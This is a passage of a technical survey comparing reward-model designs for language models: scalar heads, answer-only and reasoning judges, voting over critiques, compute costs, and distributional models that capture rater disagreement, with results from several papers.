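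*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini et al., 2024) compared the designs on problems with right and wrong answers. The answer-only judge receives one solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". The scalar baseline also receives one solution and outputs a number s between 0 and 1. Its loss is −ln s for a correct solution and −ln(1 − s) for an incorrect one, instead of the Bradley–Terry loss. Neither model can compare two solutions, so this experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the output layer.

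The team trained Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on word puzzles and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They measured how many problems were solved when each model picked the best of several solutions. The answer-only judge did "comparably or slightly better" than the scalar baseline. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems absent from the training data, the generative models beat the scalar baseline at all three sizes, especially when they reasoned before judging.

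Even the slight lead may not come from the output layer. The judge also practised writing correct solutions, through a second term in its loss:

total loss = verification loss + λ × solution-writing loss,

where λ sets the weight of the practice. Without this term, the judges did worse on every task. The scalar baseline had no such practice, though it could have had some. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier reward model that learned to write text through a temporary extra head.

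The best-known figures from *Generative Verifiers* do not compare its reasoning judge with a scalar model. For example, the abstract reports a rise on abstract algebra from 37.9%, the accuracy of the model that wrote the solutions without a verifier, to 53.5% with a reasoning judge using 32 votes. The scalar verifier reached 50%, so the reasoning judge led it by 3.5 points. On three other mathematics tests, the lead was 0.5, 1.3 and 3.1 points.

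Zhang and colleagues also trained an implicit reward model on correct and incorrect solutions. Such a model scores a response y by how much preference training has changed its probability:

r(x, y) = β ln(P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)),

where P_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model and β is a constant. This model did clearly worse than the generative judge. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) is devoted to the weakness of this design. Implicit models keep the pretrained output layer too, so keeping it does not guarantee good judgement. But they never answer a question about quality, and their poor results are not evidence against judges that do.

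One matched result favours the scalar model. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, the answer-only judge scored 1.5 points lower on RewardBench than the scalar model trained only on which response won, a gap of about two standard errors.

### Better at ranking than at scoring

*RRC* trained both designs on a newer dataset, HelpSteer3, which has 40,500 human-labelled preference examples, using the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes. With a Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct backbone, the judge ranked responses significantly more accurately than the scalar model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. But unlike the scalar model, the judge reasoned before its verdict and learned from the annotators' explanations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

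*RRC* reports that earlier work on *GRAM* found the same advantage in ranking. GRAM is an answer-only judge that learns first from unlabelled data and then from labelled preferences. It generalised considerably better than several baselines, but some of that improvement could come from the unlabelled data.

Its successor, *GRAM-R²* (2025), adds reasoning. When used to train policies, it generalised better than discriminative and generative baselines. *GRAM-R²* attributes this to the reasoning and the self-training on unlabelled data, neither of which is a property of the verdict format.

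*RRC* also found that the judge's advantage in ranking largely disappeared when its token probability became a reward. Wang and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct policy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The judge's reward was the probability it assigned to a response beating the reference response. The table shows results for policies that reason before they respond. The averages cover AlpacaEval 2 and four other tests of chat, knowledge and mathematics.

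| Reward used to train the policy | AlpacaEval 2, 3B reward model | Average of five, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B reward model | Average of five, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 | 37.0 |
| Reasoning judge, token probability | 31.4 | 37.3 | 35.8 | 36.9 |
| Judge without reasoning, token probability | 32.4 | 37.6 | 35.1 | 37.9 |
| Reasoning judge, number of wins | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.7 | 41.2 |

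With token probabilities, the judges average between 0.1 points below and 1.4 points above the scalar models. The judge without reasoning is ahead at both sizes, but a Qwen2.5-7B policy that reasons before responding averaged 0.9 points less than the scalar model. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the judge's training and the reward that reinforcement learning requires. A judge is trained to pick the better response, so the probability of its verdict measures its confidence rather than how much better that response is. It can assign a 99% probability whether the response is slightly better or much better. Reasoning makes this worse by pushing the probabilities towards 0 or 1. In a related judge that rates one response at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

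GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four responses, from best to worst, receive probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.02 as rewards, GRPO converts these into 0.60, 0.58, 0.55 and −1.73, so it reinforces the third-best response almost as strongly as the best.

To fix this, the team compares the sampled responses with one another and rewards each for its number of wins. The four responses then have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, which GRPO converts into 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training now discourages the third response. The change raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 5.0 points with the 3B judge and 2.9 points with the 8B judge.

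The improvement does not seem to come from more computation. With the same number of calls to the 3B judge, averaging the probabilities over repeated verdicts gave 30.1 on AlpacaEval 2, while counting wins gave 36.4. The judge's rankings evidently gave the policy useful information that the averaged probabilities did not.

Counting wins, however, ignores how large each difference is. If the first three responses in the example really are almost equally good, the probabilities describe them better. A scalar model's scores can also easily be turned into ranks, but Wang and colleagues did not run the obvious control of training a policy on those ranks. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using ranks as rewards, whichever design produces them.

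Mahan and colleagues derive another conversion from the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the reward relative to the reference response is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of beating that response. In the example, GRPO would convert these rewards into 0.75, 0.55, 0.42 and −1.72, which separates the top three a little more. *RRC* does not test this version. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) avoids the conversion by training the policy directly on the judge's pairwise choices.

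### A split result on Qwen3

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) trained a generative judge and a scalar model on the same preference data, using Qwen3 backbones with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The judge, also called PaTaRM, rates one response at a time by writing criteria suited to the prompt and assessing the response against them.

PaTaRM first learns to imitate written judgements, then improves through reinforcement learning on preference pairs. In the second stage, it rates each response in a pair several times. A rating of the preferred response earns a reward if it is higher than the rejected response's average rating, and a rating of the rejected response earns one if it is lower than the preferred response's average. The model therefore learns to rate responses without human ratings to copy.

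| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, easy pairs | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained judge | 78.1 | 71.0 | 79.5 | 62.8 |
| Scalar model, 8B | 86.3 | 70.3 | 84.6 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM 8B, first stage only | 78.3 | 66.4 | 79.6 | 52.7 |
| PaTaRM 8B, both stages | 84.3 | 78.7 | 82.8 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained judge | 81.9 | 73.2 | 81.0 | 64.9 |
| Scalar model, 14B | 89.9 | 70.9 | 85.8 | 56.2 |
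| PaTaRM 14B, first stage only | 80.5 | 67.2 | 79.2 | 54.5 |
| PaTaRM 14B, both stages | 87.2 | 80.3 | 86.9 | 73.0 |

The scalar models lead by 2.0 and 2.7 points on RewardBench, while PaTaRM leads by 8.4 and 9.4 points on RM-Bench. PaTaRM's RM-Bench lead is largest on the hard pairs, where style favours the worse response. After training, the scalar models were less accurate on those pairs than the untrained backbone, which suggests that they learned to rely on style.

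The training data for both designs may also overlap more with RewardBench than with the other test. About three quarters of the initial training pool came from the Skywork collection, and Jian and colleagues mark the Skywork models' RewardBench scores as possibly contaminated.

After the first stage of training, PaTaRM scored below the scalar model on both benchmarks at both sizes. It led on RM-Bench only after reinforcement learning, which the scalar model did not have, so written judgements alone did not give PaTaRM its advantage.

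The training information also differed. In the first stage, PaTaRM imitated judgements written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model. For the second stage, the team had a 32B model judge each pair eight times and kept the pairs it got right one to six times. They selected pairs this way mainly for judges that rate one response at a time, so the pairs may suit PaTaRM better than a scalar model.

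Best-of-N tests with the same models also gave mixed results. When the 8B reward models chose among eight responses by GPT-4o-mini, PaTaRM's and the scalar model's selections each won 59.9% of comparisons in AlpacaEval. When the responses came from Qwen3-4B, PaTaRM's selections won 20.0%, the scalar model's 14.7% and random ones 14.2%. The 14B judge was ahead by 0.9 points with GPT-4o-mini's responses and by 4.7 points with Qwen3-4B's.

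### Do scalar models need more data?

Jian and colleagues conclude that scalar models are "highly data-hungry", but they did not vary the amount of training data. They compared their 8B scalar model, which scored 86.3 on RewardBench, with an earlier Skywork model built on Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 92.5. They attribute the difference to Skywork's larger dataset.

The two models also differ in backbone, in how the developers selected the pairs, and possibly in contamination. Skywork's earlier models used about 80,000 pairs, only about twice the 38,670 that *PaTaRM* kept from an initial 73,381 for its two training stages. The two scalar models score almost the same on RM-Bench, at 70.3 and 70.1, so the smaller dataset had no visible effect there.

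To test the claim that scalar models need more data, researchers would need to train both designs on sets of different sizes from the same source, for example 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 pairs. If the claim is true, the judge's lead should be widest on the smallest sets. The HelpSteer2-Preference result gives a little evidence against the claim, because its scalar models beat the answer-only judge with only 6,766 training pairs.

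With enough good data, a scalar model can overtake PaTaRM on RM-Bench's hard pairs. The Llama-based 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 gets 86.5% of them right, compared with 74.7% for the 8B PaTaRM. However, the two models have different backbones, and no one has trained a judge on Skywork's training pairs. A judge might improve just as much with that data, so this result doesn't show that scalar models need more data than judges do.

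Jian and colleagues also claim that PaTaRM is more robust to wrong labels. When they flipped half of the training labels at random, the scalar model fell to chance on RewardBench, while PaTaRM dropped and then partly recovered. But flipping half the labels at random removes all information about which response is better, so a model that fits the resulting labels should end up at chance. An ordinary pairwise judge also fell to chance, from 81.4% to 49.9%. PaTaRM's robustness therefore comes from its training method and the abilities it already had, and does not extend to generative judges in general.

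### How much of the gap comes from the design?

| Comparison | Judge's input | Additional help for the judge | Judge's lead over the scalar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahan and colleagues, answer-only | Both responses | None reported | None on familiar data; about 4 to 5 points on RewardBench |
| Zhang and colleagues, answer-only | One solution | Practice in writing solutions | None or slight |
| Wang and colleagues, *RRC* | Both responses | Reasoning and human explanations | Significant on RM-Bench and JudgeBench |
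| Jian and colleagues, *PaTaRM* | One response | Reasoning, reinforcement learning and a larger model's judgements | −2.0 and −2.7 points on RewardBench; 8.4 and 9.4 on RM-Bench |

In *PaTaRM*, giving the trained judge both responses at once, without further training, raised its RewardBench score by 2.7 points at 8B and 2.5 at 14B, and its RM-Bench score by 3.2 and 2.5. This brought it roughly level with the scalar models on RewardBench, at 87.0 against 86.3 for 8B and 89.7 against 89.9 for 14B. Some of the gain may come from avoiding ties.

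If the input format helps an answer-only judge by a similar amount, it accounts for about half of the judge's estimated lead in the UltraFeedback experiment. The pretrained output layer would then account for the remaining two points or so, which is consistent with the slight advantage in *Generative Verifiers*. This calculation is rough because the two estimates come from different judges and backbones. PairRM's lower scores also suggest that the input format does not help every model equally.

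Differences in computation matter little in the comparisons with answer-only judges, but a great deal for PaTaRM, which writes out its criteria and assessment for every response. A developer could use the same computation for a larger scalar model. A larger scalar backbone makes up for the missing reasoning on RewardBench, where the 14B scalar model scores 5.6 points higher than the 8B PaTaRM, but not on RM-Bench, where it scores 7.8 points lower.

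These experiments give little reason to replace a scalar head with an answer-only judge in a system that scores familiar kinds of responses in bulk. The case for a judge is stronger when the prompts will differ from the training data and the system only has to choose the best response. But the evidence for answer-only judges comes mainly from one 8B backbone and tens of thousands of training pairs, and none of these experiments tests whether the judges would still be more accurate after training on millions of well-curated pairs.

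## Does reasoning before the verdict improve accuracy enough to justify its cost?

A generative judge usually becomes more accurate when it reasons before its verdict. In the best controlled comparison so far, reasoning raised the average over three benchmarks by about four points, but the score on the first RewardBench by only half a point. One short piece of written reasoning, called a critique, can be worth the extra computation. Voting over many critiques is harder to justify because it often adds only about a point and multiplies the computation.

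### How a reasoning judge learns

Developers usually train a reasoning judge in two stages, the first of which is imitation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, used about 8,700 preference pairs for this stage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a critique and a verdict for each pair. About a quarter of these critiques were wrong, so the team passed them to OpenAI's o3 model with the correct labels, and o3 wrote new critiques that supported those labels. The judge then learned to reproduce each critique and verdict one token at a time, by minimising

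imitation loss = −Σ ln P(next token | prompt, both responses, earlier tokens).

The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 64,000 pairs that have labels but no critiques. The judge writes seven critiques for each pair. A critique gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't, regardless of the quality of its reasoning. GRPO then adjusts each reward by comparing it with the others in the group. If five of the seven verdicts are right, each correct critique gets an adjusted reward of 0.63 and each wrong one −1.58. If all seven are right, the adjusted rewards are all zero and the pair contributes nothing to training, which is one reason developers often remove easy pairs.

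Chen and colleagues also instruct the judge to classify the prompt first. For chat prompts, the judge writes weighted criteria and applies them to both responses. For mathematics, coding and similar tasks, it solves the problem and then checks the responses against its solution.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, used similar stages to train DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a judge built on Gemma-2-27B. It writes criteria for the prompt, discusses all the responses and rates each from 1 to 10. During reinforcement learning, when there are two or more responses, it earns a reward only if it rates the best one highest. For the imitation stage, the team sometimes told the model writing the critiques which response was best. Some of the resulting critiques took shortcuts, especially on reasoning problems.

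Some judges learn to reason through reinforcement learning, without critiques to imitate. *ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems of this kind. The Reward Reasoning Model learns to reason before its verdict without annotated reasoning, and J1 develops its reasoning through online training.

In RM-R1, most of the improvement on RewardBench seems to come from reinforcement learning. The 32B backbone scored 85.8 before training and 89.5 after reinforcement learning alone. Adding written criteria, then prompt classification, then imitation raised the score to 90.1, 90.8 and 91.4. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but each of these later gains is close to the sampling error of about half a point.

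### Reasoning against answer-only training

RM-R1 includes answer-only judges with the same backbone, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the same preference pairs.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs: answer-only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| All pairs: imitation of critiques, then answer-only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| All pairs: imitation, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
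| About 9,000 pairs: answer-only | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| About 9,000 pairs: imitation of critiques | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |

When trained on all the pairs, RM-R1 leads the answer-only judge by 3.8 points on average. Reinforcement learning may account for part of this lead, because the answer-only judges did not have it. Reasoning adds 2.6 points in the comparison on 9,000 pairs, where both judges were trained only to imitate text, without reinforcement learning.

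The critiques also contain information from stronger models, which could help a judge even without written reasoning. The judge in the table's second row was trained first on the critiques and then to answer directly. It scored only 0.4 points higher than the judge trained without them, so most of the benefit seems to depend on writing the reasoning at test time.

The gain is 0.5 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. A language model produced RMB's labels, so a judge that imitates critiques by Claude and o3 may agree with those labels partly because it has learned to judge like a language model. The experiment cannot show how much of the RMB gain comes from this rather than from better judgement.

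Chen and colleagues did not train a scalar model on their data. The best published scalar model in their comparison, the 70B INF-ORM, averages 78.8, which is 2.4 points below the 32B RM-R1 judge in the table. But the training data differ. Chen and colleagues found that in about 30% of the older Skywork dataset, every rejected response contained a stray formatting marker that the preferred responses lacked. They removed those pairs, but a model trained on the full dataset could have learned the marker as a shortcut.

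### Results by model size

The team trained RM-R1 judges at three sizes, from two kinds of starting model. The table shows averages over the same three benchmarks.

| Starting model | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 73.9 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 69.2 | 79.6 | 81.5 |

The judges built on Qwen2.5-Instruct gain three to four points each time model size doubles, compared with one to three for scalar models on tests with a correct answer. Chen and colleagues report that larger models also benefit more from their training. They infer a scaling law from a straight line fitted to this trend, but the line rests on only three data points, which is weak support.

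Starting from a reasoning model helps most with mathematics. On RM-Bench's mathematics questions, the 7B judge scores 83.9 when built on a reasoning model and 67.0 when built on an ordinary one. On RMB, the judge built on the reasoning model does worse, scoring 55.1 against 66.4. At 32B, the judge built on the reasoning model scores 91.8 on mathematics and 74.1 on code, while the highest scores among the scalar models in the comparison are 71.4 and 59.4.

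A 14B reasoning model's average accuracy also rose as the limit on its critiques increased from 512 to 8,192 tokens. The same limit applied during training, so longer critiques may have improved what the model learned as well as how it performed at test time.

### Voting over several verdicts

A judge that samples its words at random can reach different verdicts when it assesses the same pair several times. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote. DeepSeek-GRM instead adds up the ratings, which preserves more information. In one published example, it critiques two JavaScript functions three times and rates them 8 and 8, 5 and 9, and 7 and 10. The totals are 20 and 27, so the second function wins even though the two tied in the first critique. The system shuffles the responses before each critique to reduce position bias.

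Liu and colleagues also trained a filter, which they call a meta reward model, to recognise critiques that lead to the correct verdict. The system adds up the ratings from only the half of the critiques that the filter scores highest.

| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 critique, most probable tokens | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
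| 1 critique, random sampling | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| 8 critiques | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| 32 critiques | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| 8 critiques, filtered | 89.8 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
| 32 critiques, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The paper reports a gain of 3.1 points from 32 critiques, measured against one randomly sampled critique. But a developer with the compute for only one critique would have the judge choose the most probable token at each step, which scores 69.9. Eight critiques add 0.7 points to that score, and 32 add 1.1. Filtering with a scalar reward model increases the 32-critique gain to 2.9 points, so the scalar model provides more than half of the improvement.

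Voting can remove only errors that vary from one critique to the next. If a judge is right 60% of the time on a particular pair, a majority of nine independent votes is right 73% of the time, but if the judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 27% of the time. More votes therefore make the wrong verdict more likely on pairs the judge usually misjudges. On PPE's coding questions, DeepSeek-GRM scored 50.1 with one critique and 49.9 with 32, both about the same as guessing.

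### A scalar model on the same backbone

Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar model from Gemma-2-27B. They used the preference data from the judge's reinforcement learning stage but left out the ratings of single responses. The scalar model was more accurate than the judge on most tests outside safety.

| Test | Scalar model | Reasoning judge, one critique |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 68.3 | 64.7 |
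| PPE Correctness | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| PPE coding questions | 68.8 | 50.1 |
| RMB, helpfulness pairs | 83.0 | 80.5 |
| RMB, harmlessness pairs | 51.0 | 76.1 |

Even with 32 filtered critiques, the judge scores lower than the scalar model on both parts of PPE. The judge scores much higher on harmlessness, but it was also trained on about a million general instruction examples that the scalar model was not trained on. The scalar model's weakness on harmlessness may therefore come from its data as much as from its design.

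The published overall scores are 68.6 for the scalar model and 69.9 for the judge, but the first is probably too low. The paper lists the scalar model's RewardBench total as 81.7, although its four section scores average 87.1. It lists a total of 87.1 for PairRM, another baseline, whose section scores average 81.7, so the two totals were probably swapped. Correcting the scalar model's total to 87.1 would raise its overall score to 70.0, about the same as the judge's 69.9.

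### Breadth and depth

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Length Scaling* whether the form of the reasoning matters as well as its length. They trained judges from Qwen3-8B-Base, using 9,000 examples for imitation and 21,000 for reinforcement learning. All the critiques consist of short units, each with a criterion, an assessment and a verdict on that criterion.

For breadth, a language model merges several independent critiques, removing duplicates and the rarest criteria, to cover many aspects of quality, such as tone, clarity and helpfulness. For depth, the model first solves the task, then uses its solution to reassess the responses on up to three criteria. A mixed judge learns breadth from preference examples and depth from correctness examples. The table compares these approaches with a judge trained on ordinary critiques, using averages over the preference and correctness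 parts of five benchmarks.

| Form of reasoning | Preference, after imitation | Correctness, after imitation | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixed | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

After imitation training, breadth of reasoning helps with subjective preference and hurts correctness, while depth does the opposite. After reinforcement learning, the two score equally on preference, but depth leads by 6.2 points on correctness. Depth is therefore the better choice for a developer who can use only one, at least when reinforcement learning follows imitation.

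The mixed judge is the most accurate in all four columns, but after reinforcement learning it leads the depth judge by only 1.6 points on preference and 1.0 on correctness. These gaps could partly reflect chance variation between training runs. Every judge in the table reasons before its verdict, so the experiment compares kinds of reasoning and does not measure how much reasoning itself helps.

Depth of reasoning may also explain why RM-R1 does well on mathematics while DeepSeek-GRM struggles with correctness. RM-R1 solves the problem before it judges, whereas DeepSeek-GRM starts by writing criteria. When Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-GRM the correct answers as a reference, its score on PPE Correctness rose from 59.8 to 91.6, which suggests that it could compare a response with a solution but often could not produce one.

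### Do verdicts survive a change of order?

A judge rewarded only for correct verdicts may still have position bias. ReflectRM, which Qin and colleagues built on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, also trains the judge to compare critiques. The judge sees two critiques of the same pair, one with a correct verdict and one with a wrong verdict, and learns to choose the better one.

At test time, ReflectRM writes eight critiques and picks the one it generated with the highest confidence. It compares each of the other seven with this critique, then takes a majority vote among those it rates better. Qin and colleagues report that the method substantially reduces position bias, improving on leading generative judges by 10.2. If this means that 10.2 percentage points more pairs get the same verdict in both orders, the leading judges must change their verdict on at least one pair in ten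 when the order is swapped.

ReflectRM's accuracy improved less. Averaged over four benchmarks, the 4B version scores 76.4, compared with 73.5 for a judge trained only on whether its verdicts were correct. At 8B, the scores are 77.3 and 76.1. The extra training examples add 1.7 points at 4B and 0.5 at 8B, and the more elaborate test-time procedure adds another 1.2 and 0.7. That procedure generates 15 pieces of text per pair (eight critiques and seven comparisons), while an ordinary reasoning judge generates one.

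### What a verdict costs

In the earlier example of a 200-token prompt with two 400-token responses, a scalar model processes 1,200 tokens, while a judge processes 1,150 and then generates its critique. ReflectRM limits each critique to 1,024 tokens and RM-R1 to 8,192. The table assumes that every critique reaches its limit and that the system processes the input only once for all 16 critiques.

| Method | Tokens processed | Relative to the scalar model |
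|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, both responses | 1,200 | 1 |
| Judge, 1 critique of 1,024 tokens | 2,174 | 1.8 |
| Judge, 16 critiques of 1,024 tokens | 17,534 | 14.6 |
| Judge, 16 critiques of 8,192 tokens | 132,222 | 110 |

Critiques are often much shorter than the limit, and the sample Chen and colleagues print is only several hundred tokens long. But writing a token takes longer than reading one. Liu and colleagues point out that a system can write eight critiques in parallel with little extra delay. Chen and colleagues suggest letting the policy generate its next batch of responses while the judge assesses the current one. Both methods save time without changing the amount of computation.

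Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a model that writes one critique of 1,024 tokens uses as much computation as a scalar model with a backbone 1.8 times the size. That increase in size is a little less than one doubling and adds perhaps one to three points on tests with a correct answer. Reasoning added 2.6 to 3.8 points in the RM-R1 experiments, so a short critique compares well. Sixteen critiques use as much computation as almost four doublings, which would add roughly 4 to 12 points if the trend continues that far. Voting has not produced gains of that size in DeepSeek-GRM. These estimates combine different benchmarks and backbones, so they are only a rough guide.

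Liu and colleagues compare voting with model size directly. On RewardBench, their 27B judge scores 88.5 by voting over 32 critiques, and a 671B judge scores 88.4 with one critique. The smaller judge had the advantage of reinforcement learning and more critiques to imitate in training. Voting doesn't save computation here. The 671B model, DeepSeek-V3, uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, so 32 critiques by the 27B judge take over 20 times as much computation as one of similar length by the larger model, though the 27B judge needs far less memory.

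*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs on mathematics with a fixed compute budget. It combined a discriminative verifier, which scores solutions without writing a critique, with self-consistency, which samples many solutions and favours the most common final answer. On AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition, this combination was up to 15.3% more accurate than the best generative verification. The discriminative verifier could be weaker when used alone, but it needs so little compute that more of the budget can go towards sampling solutions. The method depends on final answers that a program can count, so the result does not apply to open-ended requests such as writing a letter.

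### When to use each design

Reasoning judges are most useful for problems they can solve themselves. RM-R1's results on mathematics and the advantage of depth both support this, while DeepSeek-GRM's coding results show that a critique helps little when the judge cannot find the answer.

They also suit tasks whose criteria change, because a developer can put new criteria in the input without retraining the judge. Liu and colleagues tested this with criteria written by GPT-4o. On RewardBench's Chat Hard section, suitable criteria raised Gemma-2-27B's score from 59.1 to 68.0 and GPT-4o's from 76.1 to 77.8. These gains probably overstate the benefit, because the team kept only criteria that had led to the correct ratings. When GPT-4o used its own unfiltered criteria, its score did not improve.

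Written reasoning lets a person check a verdict. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, two chatbots list the symptoms of sickle cell disease. A judge trained without imitation rates the longer list higher for its relevance and organisation. RM-R1 gives accuracy the most weight and correctly picks the other response. But one of its reasons is that vision loss is not typical of the disease, although damage to the retina is a known complication. A reader can spot this questionable reason, but the training reward depends only on the verdict.

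Scalar models are better for scoring responses in bulk, and they are also more consistent. Response order cannot affect their scores, and on RMGAP a scalar model kept the same ranking across reworded prompts far more often than a much larger judge did.

With enough well-curated data, scalar models can also match or exceed the accuracy of these reasoning judges. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averages 91.9 on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, about 10 points more than the best 32B RM-R1 judge. On RM-Bench, the Qwen3-8B version scores 82.6, and Zhang and colleagues' mixed judge, which also has an 8B Qwen3 backbone, scores 82.7. The scalar model was trained on 26 million pairs and the judge on 30,000 examples, so reasoning may be a good substitute when a developer lacks preference data.

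## How does a reward model predict a distribution?

Suppose half the raters give a response 0 and half give it 4. The mean is 2, the same as for a response that every rater scores 2. A distributional reward model can tell the two responses apart by representing the spread of scores as a bell curve, a set of categories, a set of quantiles or a collection of random samples. Only some of these forms can represent a split between 0 and 4.

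Raters often disagree about the same response. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, which has four annotators for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five for each of 12,000. It counted the pairs on which annotators disagreed about the better response, leaving out those where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Annotators disagreed in this way on 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

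Wang and colleagues, who built the diffusion reward model (DRM), measured how much individual ratings differ. On HelpSteer2's scale from 0 to 4, helpfulness ratings differ by 2 points or more in 43.5% of cases, and 24.3% of cases include both low and high ratings. The figures for correctness are similar, at 42.0% and 24.2%. In MultiPref, annotators prefer opposite responses in 45.6% of pairs. Harmlessness is the exception, as annotators agree completely on 87.1% of pairs.

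Independent mistakes alone can make raters disagree often, so these figures do not prove that raters belong to groups with different values. If four raters each pick the better response 84% of the time, as InstructGPT's labeller agreement implies, and their mistakes are independent, they will be unanimous on only about half of all pairs.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or mood, or the labelling instructions. The paper's example is a college-admissions assistant that learns from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students.

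Suppose that 80% of the customers have high incomes. A response about the grant is worth 0.9 to them, and a response without it is worth 1. For the other 20%, the grant response is worth 4 and the other response is worth 0. The grant response has the higher average utility, 1.52 against 0.80, but it loses 80% of comparisons. A reward model trained with Bradley–Terry therefore scores it 1.39 points lower.

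With more than two responses, the result can also differ from majority opinion. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the probability that raters prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model that can fit any set of scores. In the example below, 60% of users rank the responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

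| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 60% of users | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to 40% of users | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average utility | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Borda count | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Bradley–Terry score, with C set to 0 | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

Response A has the highest average utility, and 60% of users prefer it to each of the others. Bradley–Terry training still ranks B first, because B wins every comparison with C.

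The Borda count and average utility give the same ranking when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response. In general, though, no method can recover average utility from comparisons alone. In the college example, if the grant response were worth only 0.3 to low-income students, the comparisons would be identical, but the response without the grant would have the higher average (0.80 against 0.78). Regression on numerical ratings avoids this problem, as long as the ratings measure utility.

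The Borda count gives less weight to extreme utilities. That hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the users with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also note that raters can gain influence by misreporting their preferences under this method.

### Bell curves

Distributional preference learning (DPL), the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, can learn a spread from ordinary preference pairs. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response and minimises

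loss = −ln Φ((μ_w − μ_l) / √(σ_w² + σ_l²)),

where w is the winner, l is the loser, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve assigns to values below z. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a random draw for the winner exceeds one for the loser.

Suppose 65% of raters prefer the earlier response with a mean of 1.2 to the one with a mean of 0.4. The average loss is 0.81 if both standard deviations are 0.5, but 0.65 if both are 1.5, because the model correctly predicts the 65% preference with the wider spread. Inconsistent labels therefore push the model towards a wider spread.

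But means only 0.27 apart with standard deviations of 0.5 would fit the 65% equally well. One pair can't show whether two responses are divisive or just close in quality, so training requires comparisons with other responses. The formula also treats the two utilities as independent, although the same rater judges both responses. If a rater is equally generous to both, the comparison doesn't reveal it.

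The method can still detect hidden context in a whole dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues computed r², the share of the variation in utility that the prompt and response account for. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. For the bell-curve model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness pairs and 0.77 on the harmlessness ones, but only 0.53 on the two together. The model had no information about which instructions applied to each pair.

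Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, also predict bell curves, but their model (URM) learns from ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. For each attribute with rating R, one version minimises

loss = ln σ + (R − μ)² / (2σ²),

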